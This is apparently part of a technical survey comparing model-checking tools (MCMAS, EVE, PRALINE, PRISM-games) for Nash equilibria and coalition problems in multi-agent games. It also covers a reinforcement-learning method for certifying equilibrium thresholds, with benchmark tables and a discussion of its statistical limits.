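*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) allows only memoryless strategies, which keeps the problem decidable when players see only part of the state. Its algorithm computes the pairs of a state and a choice of strategies for which a formula is true. In the two-door game, a memoryless strategy is a choice between pushing and waiting at each of three states, so each player has 2³ = 8 strategies. The three players can therefore choose their strategies in 8³ = 512 ways, which gives 1,536 pairs across the three states. The tool stores sets of pairs as binary decision diagrams, a format that compresses some sets well and others badly.

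EVE computes Nash equilibria for LTL goals. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, describe its input language, SRML, in which each player is a module that controls some Boolean variables. Commands such as "if x is false, x may become true" define the module's choices. For the two-door game, one could add a module for the doors that has no choices of its own. EVE then works as follows:

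1. Translate every goal into a deterministic parity automaton, and build the product with the game.
2. For each player, find the positions from which the others can make that player lose.
3. For each set W of possible winners, keep only the part of the game in which the others can punish any player outside W who deviates. Look there for a run on which everyone in W wins.

For W = {2}, the halfway run passes because players 2 and 3 can keep player 1 from b, and players 1 and 2 can keep player 3 from b. EVE can also use A-Nash to verify a given strategy if the player's module allows only that strategy.

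PRALINE, which Romain Brenguier presented in 2013, also computes Nash equilibria, but each goal must be a Büchi condition. It tracks which players are suspected of deviating, using a game that can be larger than the original by a factor exponential in the number of players. EVE avoids building this large game, but may have to solve exponentially many smaller problems.

PRISM-games handles games that involve chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that users write modules with probabilistic commands, and the tool builds the whole game from them. Users can export the strategies it synthesizes, simulate them or verify them further. Version 3.0, described in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020), added support for equilibria and for games in which players act at the same time.

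| Tool | Input | Goals | Main questions | Does it return strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS 1.3.0 | ISPL | CTL, ATL, knowledge | Can a coalition force a goal? | Witness runs and counterexamples |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | ISPL | One-goal Strategy Logic | The same, for ATL* goals | Yes |
| MCMAS-SLK | ISPL | Strategy Logic, knowledge | Any Strategy Logic formula, for memoryless strategies | Yes |
| EVE | SRML | LTL | Non-emptiness (is there a Nash equilibrium?), E-Nash, A-Nash | Yes |
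| PRALINE | Its own language | Büchi | Is there a Nash equilibrium? | Yes |
| PRISM-games 3.0 | Its own language | Probabilities, rewards | What can a coalition guarantee? Is there a Nash equilibrium? | Yes |

EVE requires an old version of OCaml, between 4.03 and 4.07, and its repository, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*, shows no release number. The University of Oxford's *EVE Online* needs no installation and can draw the strategies it finds.

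### Which coalition problems can the tools express?

MCMAS and PRISM-games can check what a fixed coalition can force. Existing software can also analyse the core when goals are yes-or-no. In their paper on cooperative games, Gutierrez and colleagues suggest using MCMAS-SL[1G] for this, because E-Core can be expressed as an ATL* formula.

That formula grows quickly with the number of players. With ten players, it contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 coalition subformulas, though at most 2,047 of them are different. If the formula is true, some run makes exactly the right players win, and any profile that produces this run is in the core.

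Expressing strong Nash equilibrium and the strong core requires Strategy Logic. MCMAS-SLK supports this logic with memoryless strategies, so it can express versions of both for such strategies. EVE and PRALINE handle only deviations by single players, and Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues leave cooperative games for future work.

PRISM-games can compute equilibria between coalitions, but the user must fix the coalitions in advance. An equilibrium between {1,2} and {3}, for example, does not rule out a joint deviation by players 1 and 3. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) left multiplayer games without predefined coalitions to future work.

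MCMAS can check the changing-coalition formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F b in the two-door game, but the user has to name the partners. Judging by their papers, none of the four tools includes the leader's search for willing partners or the geometric core test for average payoffs.

Phetmanee and colleagues note that EVE and PRISM-games do not support Stackelberg equilibria, in which a player commits to a strategy first, as the system does in rational synthesis. Their tool, StEVe, computes these equilibria for security games between a defender and attackers. One of the first tests of MCMAS-SLK showed that it can express some problems of this kind directly in Strategy Logic.

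### How large a game can they solve?

In that test, an environment cuts a cake and distributes it among the players. Čermák and colleagues looked for an environment strategy under which the players have at least one Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is fair. This is non-cooperative rational synthesis with the added requirement that an equilibrium exist. In 2014, MCMAS-SLK found a strategy for two players and a cake of size 2, but failed for a cake of size 3. The larger game has only 29 reachable states, but its encoding needed 105 Boolean variables and diagrams with about a billion nodes.

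The same tool handled 9.4 million reachable states in a protocol for 17 cryptographers, who find out whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who. Checking the strategic formula took 768 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for a similar formula without strategies. The number of states therefore poorly predicts how hard a formula is to check when it compares many strategies.

*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extends MCMAS to check a formula on a simplified model first. The result is true, false or undecided, and only an undecided result requires a more detailed model.

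Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE and MCMAS in 2020, on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. In the gossip games, servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates. In the replica games, players vote on who may access shared data. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists, with a two-hour limit.

| Game | Players | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
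|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 3 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Gossip | 4 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| Gossip | 7 | 2,187 | 203 | 5,156 | timeout |
| Gossip | 8 | 6,561 | 4,697 | timeout | timeout |
| Replica | 5 | 112 | 1.43 | 6.86 | 1,729 |
| Replica | 8 | 1,280 | 167 | timeout | timeout |

EVE was the fastest on all but the smallest games. Its advantage was larger for E-Nash, where it took 3.5 seconds on the four-player gossip game and PRALINE took 548. However, PRALINE and MCMAS have no command for E-Nash, so the comparison added two players to their games. These players each control a variable, p or q, and have the goals φ ∨ (p ↔ q) and φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). If φ holds, both win. Otherwise only one wins, and the other can win by switching its variable. The new game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the old one has one that satisfies φ, but it is also larger, so the times for deciding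 whether any equilibrium exists are a fairer comparison.

The tools can also give different answers, because they allow different strategies. In one family of three-player games, EVE found equilibria where PRALINE and MCMAS found none, because only EVE lets players see past actions. In another family, MCMAS found equilibria in games with 6 and 9 states but not in one with 12, where the players needed memory. A negative result from MCMAS-SLK therefore shows only that no memoryless equilibrium exists.

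EVE's main bottleneck is translating the goals and the game description into a parity game. In one experiment, two robots crossed a grid, and the E-Nash check used a formula that forbids collisions. Enlarging the grid from 4×4 to 5×5 raised the average time from 1.6 to 22.5 seconds. The larger grid needs three bits per coordinate instead of two, which makes the formula longer and its automaton harder to build.

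### Learning when the transition probabilities are unknown

Omar Adalat, Edwin Hamel-De le Court and Francesco Belardinelli address this case in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. Players interact in episodes of limited length and may randomise. Each player has a goal in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences. A player's payoff is the probability of achieving this goal, and each player has a threshold for that probability.

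The task is to find an equilibrium that meets the threshold of one chosen player. The other players still pursue their own goals, but their thresholds need not be met. As in cooperative rational synthesis, the output is a complete profile, but here the chosen player must also have no reason to deviate. The target in the experiments is a 0.05-equilibrium, in which no single player can raise their probability of success by more than 0.05.

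The method has four steps:

1. Compile each goal into a reward automaton. This is a deterministic finite automaton for the goal that also gives the player a reward at the end of the episode: 1 if the goal holds, and 0 otherwise.
2. Train all the players together on these rewards. Each player's observations include the state of their automaton.
3. Estimate how much each player could gain by deviating. To do this, freeze the others' strategies and train that player further. If the gains add up to more than 0.05, train the whole profile once more, for up to 25% of the original number of steps.
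4. Run the final profile on new episodes, and compute a confidence interval for each player's probability of success. If the lower end is at or above the threshold, the threshold is certified.

The average reward in step 1 equals the probability of achieving the goal. Learning algorithms often discount later rewards, which can change the ranking of strategies when episodes can end early. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. A strategy that always succeeds in round 100 is then worth 0.37, while one that succeeds in round 1 half the time is worth 0.495. Adalat and colleagues bound this distortion and note that it disappears without discounting.

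Step 4 uses Hoeffding's inequality. If a fraction p̂ of n episodes succeeds, then the true probability lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of p̂, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043. To make the intervals for m players hold together, the method replaces δ with δ/m, which gives a margin of 0.047 for two players. Certifying a threshold of 0.4 then takes at least 447 successes.

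### What the learners achieved

Adalat and colleagues tested five learning algorithms. In IPPO and IQL, each player learns independently. PR2-IPPO and PR2-IQL add a model of how the others might respond. Nash-Q keeps a table of payoffs for every joint action and computes an equilibrium at each state. Each algorithm also has a version with counterfactual experience replay (CER), which reuses a recorded episode as if the automaton had started in a different state. For comparison, they trained each algorithm on handwritten rewards.

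The eight environments come from five families:

- In Pursuit Classic, a guard tries to keep intruders from a target, which they must reach without a collision.
- In Pursuit Capture, the guard tries to touch an intruder. Both Pursuit games have versions with one and two intruders.
- In Coins, each player must collect a coin of their own colour before one of the other colour.
- In Stag Hunt, two players must both choose "stag" twice in a row, and then keep making the same choice as each other until the episode ends.
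- In Commons Harvest, four players must each collect an apple without being zapped.
- In Territory, each player must make the first claim to a resource, and a tie does not count.

For each environment, the table shows the algorithm with the highest success rate for any one player. The rates are averages over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 new episodes. "Gain" is the sum of the improvements that single players found in step 3.

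| Environment | Algorithm | Thresholds | Success rates | Runs certified, out of 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, guard and 1 intruder | PR2-IPPO | 0.1, 0.75 | 0.979, 0.020 | 5, 0 | 0.000 |
| Capture, guard and 1 intruder | PR2-IPPO | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0, 5 | 0.000 |
| Classic, guard and 2 intruders | PR2-IQL-CER | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.011, 0.975, 0.975 | 0, 5, 5 | 0.008 |
| Capture, guard and 2 intruders | IQL-CER | 0.05, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.030, 0.969, 0.969 | 0, 5, 5 | 0.002 |
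| Coins | IPPO-CER | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.507, 0.503 | 5, 5 | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | Nash-Q-CER | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.000, 1.000 | 5, 5 | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest | IQL-CER | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.817, 0.608, 0.001, 0.005 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.206 |
| Territory | IQL | 0.25, 0.2 | 0.923, 0.054 | 5, 1 | 0.031 |

Of the 20 players, 11 had their threshold certified in all five runs. Only 11 of the 40 learned profiles had every player's threshold certified: all five in Coins, all five in Stag Hunt and one in Territory. The choice of algorithm may contribute to this, because it rewards a high success rate for one player even if the others fail. The problem requires only one player's threshold to hold, so a profile in which other players fail can still be a solution if it is an equilibrium.

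### What is proved and what is estimated

For each fixed strategy profile, the certificate gives intervals for the success rates. These intervals are provably all correct together with probability at least 95%, however the players learned their strategies. But the certificate does not show that the profile is an equilibrium.

Adalat and colleagues also prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists in their finite-horizon games, though it need not meet anyone's threshold. They prove that Nash-Q approaches an equilibrium under certain conditions: it must keep updating every reachable state and joint action, and small errors in the estimated payoffs must not cause large changes in the value of the equilibrium it selects.

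Even then, Nash-Q may select an equilibrium that misses a threshold. Suppose two equilibria have success probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.45), and both players have a threshold of 0.4. The version in the experiments selects the first because its total is higher. Nash-Q finished only on Stag Hunt and reached the 96-hour time limit in every other environment. The other algorithms have no general guarantee of convergence.

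The deviation gains are only estimates, because step 3 can miss a better strategy. In two-player Capture, for example, Adalat and colleagues computed that the intruder can hold the guard's probability of success down to about 0.130. The guard's probability of success in a 0.05-equilibrium can therefore be at most about 0.18, so the guard's threshold of 0.3 cannot be met.

By the minimax theorem, the guard must have a strategy that succeeds with probability about 0.130 whatever the intruder does. The guard's success rate in the learned profiles was 0.000, so it could gain about 0.13 by switching to that strategy. That is more than twice the tolerance of 0.05, but the search found a gain of 0.000. If the computed value is right, these profiles are not 0.05-equilibria.

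Random variation is another problem, because the search compared strategies on only 32 episodes in Coins, Commons Harvest and Territory. Adalat and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 0.52 for two players, ten times the tolerance. By their formula, a margin of 0.05 would take about 3,500 episodes, and even that many would not reveal deviations that the training never found.

Failing to learn a suitable profile does not show that none exists, because more training or a different algorithm might find one. In Capture, the impossibility result came from a separate calculation of what the guard can achieve, not from the failed training.

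The method retrains one player at a time, so it cannot detect gains that require players to change strategy together. If both players in Stag Hunt always chose "hare", neither could achieve the goal by switching alone, so the exact gain would be zero even though both could win by switching together. The learned Stag Hunt profiles avoid this problem because both players already succeed almost every time. In Coins, each player succeeds only about half the time, and both might do better if they agreed to leave each other's coins alone.
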